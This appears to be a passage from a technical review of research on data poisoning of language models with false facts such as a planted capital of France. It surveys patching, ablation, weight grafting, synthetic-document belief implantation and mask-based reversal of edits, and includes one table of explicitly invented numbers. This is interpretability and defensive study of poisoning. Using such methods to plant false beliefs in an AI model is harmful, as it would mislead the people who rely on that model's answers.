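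Another option is to replace the vectors at every position after some layer, say layer 24. The early layers of one model then feed the late layers of the other. *Same Targets, Different Computation* uses a comparison of this kind to ask whether a change in a model's late layers also works after the base model's early layers. Applied to a poisoned fact, the test could have any of these results (the numbers are invented):

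| Location of the damage | Clean early, clean late | Clean early, poisoned late | Poisoned early, clean late | Poisoned early, poisoned late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late layers | +4.5 | −3.0 | +4.0 | −3.5 |
| Early layers | +4.5 | +4.0 | −3.0 | −3.5 |
| Both together | +4.5 | +4.0 | +4.0 | −3.5 |

In the last row, the poisoned late layers produce "Marseille" only if the poisoned early layers have prepared for it, so neither half is enough alone. A difference-in-differences picks out this case:

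$$I = (D_{PP} - D_{PC}) - (D_{CP} - D_{CC})$$

The first subscript shows whether the early layers are poisoned ($P$) or clean ($C$), and the second shows the same for the late layers. $I$ is 0 in the first two rows, where the early and late layers change the answer independently, and −7 in the last, where their effects depend on each other.

### Removing attention heads

Churina and colleagues treat head ablation as their main evidence and patching as a check on it. They ablated a head by removing its output at the final position, then measured how much this changed the model's preference for "Paris" over "Marseille". A rise means the head was promoting "Marseille", and a fall means it was promoting "Paris".

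The heads with the largest effects were mostly in the later layers of the 3B model, but in the 0.5B model some were much earlier, including in layer 1. Only a few heads in either model had large effects, and Churina and colleagues conclude that specific late components are responsible for the false answers.

Without the same ablations in a control model trained on truthful data, it's hard to know whether those heads are related to the poisoning. Removing one of the extraction heads that Geva and colleagues found in unpoisoned models should change the answer whether the model has learned "Paris" or "Marseille". A head is more likely to be involved in the poisoning if removing it raises the true answer's score in the poisoned model but has little effect in the control.

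Ablation can also miss parts that matter. Deng cites McGrath and colleagues' *The Hydra Effect* (2023) for the finding that a model's remaining layers can partly make up for one that has been knocked out, a form of self-repair. With self-repair, as with the redundancy that Hochman and colleagues found, a head may contribute to "Marseille" even if removing it alone has no effect.

Newer experiments often weaken several layers together. When Deng removed the contribution of the last layers in Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on the negation pairs fell only from 98% to 95%, but the failures were concentrated on the pairs with large dips. A small average effect can therefore hide a large effect on a few questions, and possibly on a few poisoned facts.

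### Attention patches in other models

Pham and colleagues ran a version of the experiment that avoids some of these problems. In each of their four models, they took the output of one attention block in the clean version and put it at the final position in the version trained on conflicting facts. This keeps what earlier layers added to the residual stream, so a late patch isn't guaranteed to succeed.

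The table includes only cases in which the conflicted model gave the answer that was absent from the clean model's training data. It shows how often intervening on the best single layer switched the conflicted model to the other answer. Layer numbers start at 0.

| Model | Layers | Invented people | Real-world facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 21.4% (layer 44) | 14.1% (layer 46) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 61.9% (layer 14) | 42.5% (layer 14) |
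| OPT-2.7B | 32 | 66.5% (layer 28) | 30.3% (layer 28) |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 58.6% (layer 35) | 27.4% (layer 33) |

The best layer was close to the output in every model, so late effects are not specific to Qwen2.5. However, Pham and colleagues had chosen to focus on later layers because the logit lens showed stronger contributions there, so their results are better evidence that late attention matters than that early layers don't.

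A successful patch also doesn't show that poisoning damaged the attention block itself. Late attention at the final position carries information from the subject, so the clean output may differ because the clean model has a different subject vector. Patching the block's output bypasses the problem whether it lies in the block or in the subject vector.

Results from experiments with invented people may not hold for real-world facts. In Qwen3-4B, patching layer 35, which worked best for invented people, switched only 14.6% of the real-world answers. Patching individual attention heads worked better than patching whole layers. But heads that specialised in one of two competing facts were far more common for invented people than for real-world facts, which Pham and colleagues think partly explains the lower success rate on real-world facts. They found no single circuit that handles all conflicts,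 and suggest that separate circuits may encode the competing answers.

### From activations to weights

Activation patching shows where information starts to affect the answer, which may be far from the weights that supply it. *Weight Patching* (2026) makes this distinction when it compares interventions on activations and weights. The distinction matters for poisoning because training changes activations only by changing weights.

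For a time, researchers tried to close this gap by editing weights. If a change at the suspected location altered the answer, they took that as confirmation. Hase and colleagues challenged this in 2023 with the editing results described earlier, arguing that a successful edit doesn't show that the location was necessary. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) questions the same inference.

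In *Multiple Streams of Relation Extraction*, Nief, Richardson and colleagues (2025) train a model on new facts and then transfer some of the resulting weights back into the original model. This tests the changes that training made, rather than changes that a model editor could make.

They call the method dynamic weight grafting, because the weights can differ from one token position to the next within a single prompt. For component $c$, such as one matrix in one layer, and token position $t$, the model uses

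$$\theta_c(t) = \begin{cases} \theta_c^{\text{original}} & \text{if } \gamma_c(t) = 0 \\ \theta_c^{\text{trained}} & \text{if } \gamma_c(t) = 1 \end{cases}$$

The researchers choose each $\gamma_c(t)$. They could use the trained weights while the model processes "France" and the original ones everywhere else. Attention at the final position would then use the keys and values that the trained weights produced at "France".

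Patching a whole vector deletes everything the receiving model has computed so far at that position. A grafted block instead takes the existing vector, computes what the trained model would add to it, and leaves the rest unchanged.

### Two routes for a newly trained fact

Nief and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL, Pythia-2.8B, Gemma-1.1-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. They trained each model on almost 10,000 texts about 1,000 invented film casts, written as short articles and as questions and answers. They then tested the models with prompts such as "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with", where the correct continuation was the co-star from the training text. They counted an answer as correct if the first token of the co-star's name was among the model's five most likely next tokens.

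| Positions with trained weights | Top-five accuracy |
|---|---|
| The actor's name and the final token | Close to the fully trained model |
| Everything except these | Near zero |
| Only the final token | For example, 53% in Gemma |
| Only the actor's name | For example, 28% in GPT-2 XL |

The last two rows correspond to separate routes. In **enrichment**, the trained weights add the new fact to the vector at the actor's name, and the original weights can then extract it. In **recall**, the original weights process the name, and the trained weights at the final token supply the new fact just before the model answers. Most models needed both routes to match full training, but sometimes one was enough.

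Recall was much stronger in Gemma and Llama than in GPT-2 XL and Pythia. A model trained on "A starred with B" usually doesn't learn "B starred with A", and the researchers used this to find the weights responsible for recall. They trained one model on a single order and another on both, then tested both models on the order the first hadn't seen. Both had learned the task, but only the second had learned the answers.

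In Gemma and Llama, moving weights from the second model to the first at the final token restored most of the performance when the weights came from the last quarter of the layers. The most important weights in those layers were in the MLP blocks and the output projection, the attention matrix that converts what the heads have gathered into a vector for the residual stream. The weights that determine where the heads attend mattered little, as long as the model had already learned the task.

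False training text that names Marseille as the capital of France could work through recall or enrichment. If it works through recall, the "France" vector could still supply "Paris" while late-layer weights add "Marseille" at "is". If it works through enrichment, the "France" vector itself would favour "Marseille", and repairing the late layers might not help. Grafting the poisoned weights into a truthful control model at "France" only, and then at "is" only, would show which route is enough to produce the false answer.

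Nief and colleagues came closest to this by shuffling the casts of real films, and got similar results. They describe this as overwriting existing information. However, their main test prompt didn't name the film, and a well-known actor has had many co-stars, so a prompt like "Keanu Reeves starred in a movie with" has no single true answer for the planted name to replace, unlike a question about a capital. The score also measures only whether the new name appears, not what happens to the old ones.

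The top-five rule is also lenient. In one example of recall in Gemma, the answer counted as correct because the target "Uta" ranked fifth, with a probability of 0.8%, while "John" had 90.1%. The reported 53% therefore doesn't measure how often the model would give the right name.

Each route alone had a weaker effect when the researchers lowered the learning rate and mixed ordinary text into the training data. The same happened when they trained Gemma on Wikipedia articles about twenty recent films, although the two positions together still recovered nearly the full effect. Mixing weights can also disrupt a model so much that it puts most of its probability on common words such as "the". None of the four models came from the Qwen family, so it is still unknown which route Qwen2.5 uses.

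### The same reversal in Qwen2.5 and Llama-3

Deng trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B to reverse a preference and found signs that they did so at different depths. The task used the pairs of prompts described earlier, in which a small change such as adding "not" reverses the correct answer. Deng trained the models to give the opposite answers using LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices that are added to them. After 150 steps, both models gave the reversed answers 100% of the time.

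He then compared commit depth, the last point at which the internal preference differs from the final answer, measured as a fraction of the model's depth.

| Model | Before reversal | After reversal | Approximate shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (28 layers) | 0.52 | 0.64 | 3 layers later |
| Llama-3-8B (32 layers) | 0.44 | 0.41 | 1 layer earlier |

Qwen2.5's middle layers still strongly favoured the old answer, by up to 1.13 points on average, before later layers reversed that preference. Deng describes this as a late patch over an intact old preference, and Llama's change as a rewrite in the middle layers.

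The two models' weights changed in similar layers, with about half of the total change in the later half of the layers in both. Deng concludes that the models differ in what the changes do. Measuring which layers changed most during poisoning may therefore reveal little about where the false answer takes over.

The comparison is suggestive, but the evidence is weak. Llama's shift was only about one layer, and Deng reports a single run for most of his experiments. He also found elsewhere that the logit lens greatly overstated how wrong Llama's middle layers were. He checked several other trained models by transplanting vectors, but reports no such check for the reversed ones. The task also requires combining the words of a prompt rather than recalling a fact from the weights.

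If the difference carries over to facts, the results of Churina and colleagues may partly reflect their use of Qwen2.5 for every model. Training on a false fact might leave "Paris" detectable in the middle layers of Qwen2.5 but replace it there in Llama-3, even if both models gave the same answer. Removing the late push towards "Marseille" could then restore "Paris" in Qwen2.5 but not in Llama-3. The results might not even carry over to newer Qwen models. In a separate comparison of base and instruction-tuned models, Qwen3-8B behaved more like Llama-3 than like Qwen2.5, although the effect was not statistically significant.

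Late layers also play a part in other model families. Pham and colleagues switched answers in four models, including a Llama, by patching attention in late layers, and Nief and colleagues found recall in the last quarter of the layers in Gemma and Llama. Neither experiment shows what remained of a displaced answer in the middle layers, which is where Deng's two models differed most. A direct comparison would involve training Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on the same false capitals, with a truthful control for each, and patching both at "France" as well as at "is".

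## Finding out whether the true fact is still there

A poisoned model that answers "Marseille" may have lost the link between France and Paris, or it may have kept that link but formed a stronger one between France and Marseille. Restoring "Paris" by patching in vectors from a clean model can't show which happened, because the answer may come from the clean vectors. Other tests change the question, the later training, or the poisoned weights, and they can provide evidence about three different claims.

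| Claim | Meaning | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Erased | The weights no longer link France to Paris | "Paris" never returns unless the test supplies it, and relearning it takes as long as learning a new fact |
| Outcompeted | The link remains, but "Marseille" scores higher | "Paris" returns with a different kind of question, or when researchers weaken the false answer |
| Quickly relearned | A little true text brings "Paris" back | "Paris" needs fewer true statements than a comparable fact the model never knew |

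A fact could be both outcompeted and quickly relearned. It could also be partly erased, with a remnant too weak to affect any answer but strong enough to speed up relearning. Complete erasure is the hardest claim to support, since an untried test might still recover the fact.

### Using a capital without naming it

Tian and Rizoiu built a game, Guess the Capital, in which a model uses its knowledge of a country's capital without being asked to name it. A fixed program must pick the capital from eight city cards using only the model's answers to seven questions. For each question, the model is given four of the cities and answers whether the capital is among them. The model never sees the full set of eight cards, and its training text doesn't mention the game.

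For a list of cities $S$, the model's leaning is

$$\ell(S) = \log p(\text{true} \mid S) - \log p(\text{false} \mid S)$$

The program compares $\ell(S)$ with the leaning for the other four cities and counts the answer as a yes if it is at least as high. This comparison cancels any general tendency to answer "true". The program then picks the city that best fits all seven answers.

Any two cities have different correct answers to four of the seven questions, so the program can still identify the right city if one answer is wrong. If the true capital is Paris and the planted one is Berlin, Berlin can rank above Paris only if at least three of those four answers match Berlin, or if two do and a tie-break favours it.

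The table shows averages over five training runs per model. The poisoned models trained on 1,000 false statements about each targeted capital, while the truthful controls trained on data with true statements in the same places. In the direct test, the researchers compared the two capitals' scores after the beginnings of five ordinary sentences.

| Model | Poisoned model prefers false capital directly | False card picked: control → poisoned | True card picked: control → poisoned |
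|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100.0% | 1.6% → 5.6% | 88.7% → 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97.2% | 1.8% → 4.9% | 91.4% → 87.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 96.4% | 2.4% → 6.8% | 84.7% → 79.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Base | 99.6% | 0.3% → 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% |
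| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | 2.6% → 6.4% | 84.2% → 78.9% |

The models preferred the false capital in 95.8% to 100% of direct comparisons, but false choices in the game rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. Tian and Rizoiu present this as a gap between what a direct test measures and what a model does with a fact. It is also good evidence that the true fact survives. The poisoned Qwen2.5-3B's yes-or-no answers led to the true capital in 87.6% of games, where random picks would succeed in 12.5%, so those answers must depend on information about the true capital.

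The poisoned training text still contained 465 true statements about each targeted capital, which could have preserved the true fact. In a separate experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B, the researchers replaced every true statement about the targeted capitals with a false one, and the poisoned models still picked the true card in 81.1% to 93.5% of games.

The game's error correction doesn't explain the difference between the game and the direct test, though it could hide some of the damage. On single questions that separate the two capitals, the poisoned 0.5B model gave the answer that fits the false one 42.4% of the time, compared with 27% to 29% for truthful models. That increase is about the same as in the full game, and 42.4% is still far below the 100% in the direct test. Having eight cities to choose from doesn't explain the difference either, because the same model chose the false capital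 94.5% of the time when it scored all eight as direct answers.

The type of question seems to matter most. The false training text consisted of sentences like those in the direct test, so the model may have learned to complete such sentences with the false capital without connecting that city to France in other contexts. A related test of three poisoned 1.5B models supports this. Asked for the currency or continent of a country's capital, the models gave the false city's on 63 of 231 questions when they had to name the capital first, but on only one when they could answer straight away. For instance, after naming Berlin as the capital of Chile, one model gave the euro as the currency, but without naming a capital it gave the Chilean peso. This is weaker evidence than the game, because a model can find Chile's currency without using its capital.

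### Correct answers that are close to changing

A model that still gives the right answer may also have changed a lot. In the Qwen2.5-0.5B runs with 500 false statements per capital, the true answer's lead shrank from 18.4 to 0.15 nats (natural-logarithm units) per token for the capitals the model still got right. This means the true capital's per-token probability advantage fell from a factor of about 98 million to 1.16.

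The shift also affected the game. After poisoning, the model switched from the true card to the false one in 63 games, 26 of which were about capitals it still got right in the direct test. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, 12 of the 18 switches were about such capitals. Two truthful models trained with different seeds produced only about 3 and 1.5 switches for these capitals.

With this normal disagreement subtracted, the false card gained 6.1 percentage points in the 0.5B model for capitals that passed the direct test and 6.6 for those that failed it. Both intervals are wide, but passing the test didn't mean that a fact was unaffected. The questions a model still answers correctly are therefore also worth examining in a layer-by-layer study of poisoning.

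### Training on ordinary text or on the truth

Tian and Rizoiu tested whether background replay, which continues training without any text about the targeted countries, would remove the false answer and bring back the true one. This might happen if the false answer were only a weak, recent addition. After replay with four times as many tokens as the poisoning, 13 of 24 direct answers were still false in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 12 of 24 in SmolLM2-1.7B, with one run per model.

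In three other Qwen2.5-1.5B runs, replay raised the number of answers beginning with the false city from 121 to 146 out of 165. The replay text in these runs was 120 statements about the geography of other countries, which may have taught the models to start more answers with a city. Unrelated text did not reliably bring back the true answers.

Training on true statements about the targeted countries restored the models' preference for the true capital. In the experiment where the poisoned text had kept some true statements, the corrected models preferred the true capital in all 165 comparisons at the first check, after 512 updates. This shows that the models can relearn the fact, but not that it was still there, because the training text supplied the answer.

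To show that relearning is unusually quick, researchers could compare how many true statements it takes to restore "Paris" with how many false ones it takes to teach the same poisoned model that the capital is Lyon. Both answers have to replace "Marseille", but the model has learned only "Paris" before. Researchers could also train the model on the true capitals of half of the poisoned countries and test it on the other half. If "Paris" came back without any new text about France, it must have survived in the weights.

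The false association can also survive correction. In the same experiment, the true capital's median lead was only 4.5 to 5.1 nats in the corrected models, compared with 12.9 to 16.8 in truthful models given the same extra training. When instructed to use the false capital, the previously poisoned models did so in 125 of 165 games and the others in 72. Correction therefore seems to have made the models favor the true answer without removing the false one, and poisoning can likewise leave the true answer in place.

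In the experiment that had replaced all true statements, the corrected models preferred the true capital in 96.4% to 100% of direct comparisons, but on average they picked the true card in only 10.8% of games. Truthful models that received the same correction picked it in 88.4%. Tian and Rizoiu conclude that correction restores the answer but not the decisions that depend on it.

"Restores" is misleading because between 81.1% and 93.5% of the decisions were already right before the correction. Correction seems to have broken the models' ability to play the game. They answered "true" to 50.1% of the questions for which that was correct and to 49.0% of the others, so their answers were almost unrelated to the correct ones. They also did badly on questions that group the true and false capitals together, where it doesn't matter which of the two the model favours. They picked the false card in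 only 25 of 825 games. Failure in the game is therefore not evidence that the true fact is gone.

The collapse may also be specific to this set-up. It occurred in all three runs, but only with one model and one type of fact. When the poisoned text kept some true statements, correction lowered average game accuracy only from 88.8% to 82.7%, and the differences from the truthful models went in both directions. Corrected Llama and Gemma models lost the ability to make decisions even when they had never trained on false capitals.

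A false answer can also fade without the true one replacing it. In another experiment, Tian and Rizoiu trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on Facebook posts claiming that police had arrested 183 people for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. Police had taken legal action against 183 people but charged only 24 over deliberately lit fires. Later in training, replies giving 183 as the number charged fell from 22 to 3 out of 48, but no final model gave 24. Models trained on corrected posts didn't give 24 either, so the models may never have learned the true figure.

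### Asking in Russian and asking for reasons

Churina and colleagues trained their models on English text and asked them about the facts in both English and Russian. Correct answers became less common in both languages as training went on. More of the English answers matched the planted ones, while more of the Russian answers matched neither the true answer nor the planted one.

The decline in correct Russian answers suggests that poisoning did more than change how the models complete certain English sentences. The false content may have little to do with the decline, though, because thousands of steps of training on short English texts could have weakened the models' Russian. Asking a truthful control the same Russian questions would show how much of the decline comes from the extra training. It would also help to report the difference between the scores of the true and false answers in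 Russian, since a reply that matches neither doesn't show which one the model scores higher.

In another test, Churina and colleagues gave poisoned models a question with the false answer and asked for the reasoning behind it. They report that the models gave coherent reasons up to about step 300, but that after about step 1,000 their replies broke down into repetition or unrelated remarks.

Their own examples don't divide so neatly by training step. One 7B model was already repeating itself at step 300, while a 3B model trained with 10% false statements still wrote fairly coherently about Marseille at step 1,131. The later replies also look more like a side effect of the training text than a sign of what happened to the facts. When asked why Marseille is the capital of France, one model imitated the social media posts it had trained on, writing that it was planning a long weekend there and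 wanted tips on neighbourhoods. In Tian and Rizoiu's experiments, training on only truthful text made a Llama model repeat a passage from that text.

The coherent replies contain some evidence that true facts survived. One model's reply described the Lusitania as the supposedly unsinkable ship that sank on its maiden voyage, and added that the White Star Line had built it and that more than 1,500 people died. The question mentioned neither the White Star Line nor the death toll, and both details belong to the Titanic. The model seems to have kept what it had learned about the Titanic and attached the wrong name, although some of the details may have come from the poisoned texts. Another model answered "okapi" to a question about a striped animal related to horses, and its explanation placed okapis in the giraffe family, which contradicts the question. Its knowledge of okapis had evidently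 not changed to fit the new answer.

### Facts implanted on purpose

Safety researchers sometimes implant false facts deliberately, for example to test how a model behaves when it takes something untrue for granted. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared three ways of doing this, mostly in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3:

- **Prompting** puts a persuasive case for the false fact into the instructions that precede a conversation.
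- **Mechanistic editing** directly calculates a change to selected weights. The researchers used a method called AlphaEdit.
- **Synthetic document finetuning** trains the model on generated articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat the false fact as true.

The third method is the closest to poisoning, but it gives a false fact much more support. Slocum and colleagues usually implanted one fact at a time, using 40,000 documents that described a world in which it was true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web texts. They trained small added matrices and left the original weights unchanged. *Layer of Truth* used mostly short texts covering 52 facts, with no ordinary text mixed in.

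Slocum and colleagues then challenged the models by telling them they had just been trained on something false and should reason from first principles, asking them to find the error in a text that assumed the false fact, and having another model argue against them over four turns. The models often abandoned false facts implanted by prompting or editing. They kept most of those implanted with documents, except some that contradicted basic knowledge. Longer reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens, made almost no difference.

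The true fact can still be available despite such persistence, as it was in two models. One had learned that cakes bake best at 450°F instead of 350°F. Its reasoning mentioned both temperatures and described 350°F as common advice, but its final answer was still 450°F. The other, trained to treat gravity as an inverse cube law, used that law in physics problems but labelled it false when asked to criticise a text that contained it.

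Slocum and colleagues found that implanted facts were most fragile when they contradicted basic knowledge, as a false capital of France would. This is a reason to expect "Paris" to survive in a poisoned model too. However, Churina and colleagues trained far smaller models on repeated statements without ordinary text, and those models may have changed more.

Slocum and colleagues also tested the models with truth probes, which are trained to separate the vectors of true statements from those of false ones. Probes trained on general knowledge mostly classed the implanted statements as true and the original facts as false, except for the least plausible implanted facts. But these statements already contained an answer, so the result shows how the model represented "350°F" when the input included it, not whether the model could still produce that temperature by itself.

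In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in an 8-billion-parameter Llama and trained probes to tell them apart. The probes detected most of the false facts, but missed all of those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about recent events before that date. The model had no true answer to lose for the later events, so these cases reveal little about poisoning. Even the successful probes may have detected something other than falsity. For example, the documents about false facts used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does, and the researchers suspect that the probes relied on this difference.

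A model may also accept a false statement because training has made it less critical of claims in general. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, models trained on documents about a single false fact lost much of their ability to tell real entities from invented ones. One could test for this by checking whether a poisoned model also accepts false statements about countries that do not appear in the poison.

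Training on a narrow topic leaves another kind of trace, which can be mistaken for a change to a fact. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares how models process 10,000 unrelated web texts before and after such training. The researchers averaged the difference between the two models' vectors at each of the first five tokens and decoded the result into words. In a Gemma model trained on false baking facts, these words included "Culinary" and "masterful". Twenty of the 33 trained models had implanted false facts.

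Such a trace shows what the training was about but not whether the original fact survived. A model trained on true baking facts would probably have a similar trace. Since *Layer of Truth* trained its models entirely on statements about a few dozen facts, some of the differences between its early and late checkpoints may be traces of this kind. A control model trained on true statements should have most of the same traces. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the traces, though sometimes the model then learned the intended content less well.

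### Reversing edits with a single mask

To show that a false answer is only suppressing the true one, researchers can weaken the false answer without supplying the true one. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, using models edited with ROME, which changes a single matrix, and MEMIT, a related method that edits many facts at once across several layers.

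Their mask $K$ is a table of ones and zeros with the same shape as the edited matrix $\hat{W}$. Multiplying the two entry by entry, $\hat{W} \odot K$, keeps some weights and sets the rest to zero. The researchers trained one mask on 3,000 edits so that the original answers would score higher than the edited ones. The training also limited how many weights the mask could remove and kept the model's other outputs close to the original model's. They then applied the mask to edits of other facts.

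| Method | Model | Weights removed from the masked layer | Training edits reversed | Unseen edits reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 83% | 82% |
| ROME | LLaMA-3.2 | 10.0% | 90% | 79% |
| ROME | Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3% | 87% | 68% |
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 82% | 74% |
| MEMIT | LLaMA-3.2 | 8.8% | 87% | 78% |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9% | 88% | 70% |

An edit counts as reversed if the original answer scores higher than the edited one. According to the abstract, 80% of the training edits and over 70% of the unseen ones were reversed, but for ROME in Qwen2.5 the figure for unseen edits was only 68%. By a stricter measure, which requires the masked model's top prediction to match the original model's, 60% to 78% of the unseen cases recovered.

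The unseen edits are the important ones because the mask was never trained on those facts. It couldn't contain their original answers, so those must have come from the rest of the model. The test and training facts shared the same ten relations, so the mask could have learned to favour typical answers for each relation, but that wouldn't easily explain why the top prediction so often matched the original model's.

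Holmov and colleagues conclude that the edits suppress the original facts instead of overwriting them. In their account, the edited layer adds an unusually strong signal to the residual stream, which attention in later layers focuses on too much. In GPT-2 XL, the average probability of the answer was 4.5% for the original facts and 87% for the facts edited with ROME. The evidence is weaker for LLaMA-3.2, where the probability rose only from about 0.002% to 0.02%. When the researchers applied the mask during editing, the success rate of the edits fell from 98% to 38%. They call the mechanism necessary for edits to succeed, but more than a third succeeded without the masked weights.

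These results don't transfer directly to poisoning, because an edit leaves most of the model unchanged. ROME adds a change to one matrix, and subtracting it would restore the original model exactly, so it is unsurprising that the original fact survives elsewhere. But thousands of steps of continual pre-training can change every matrix, including the ones that supplied "Paris".

The same method could still be useful for a poisoned model. Researchers could train a mask to bring back the true answers to half of the poisoned facts and test it on the other half. The mask would have to set weights to zero, as Holmov and colleagues' mask does, because returning them to their original values could restore facts that the poisoning had erased. If the model then answered "Paris" for France, a fact the mask was never trained on, the poisoned weights must still have contained that answer.
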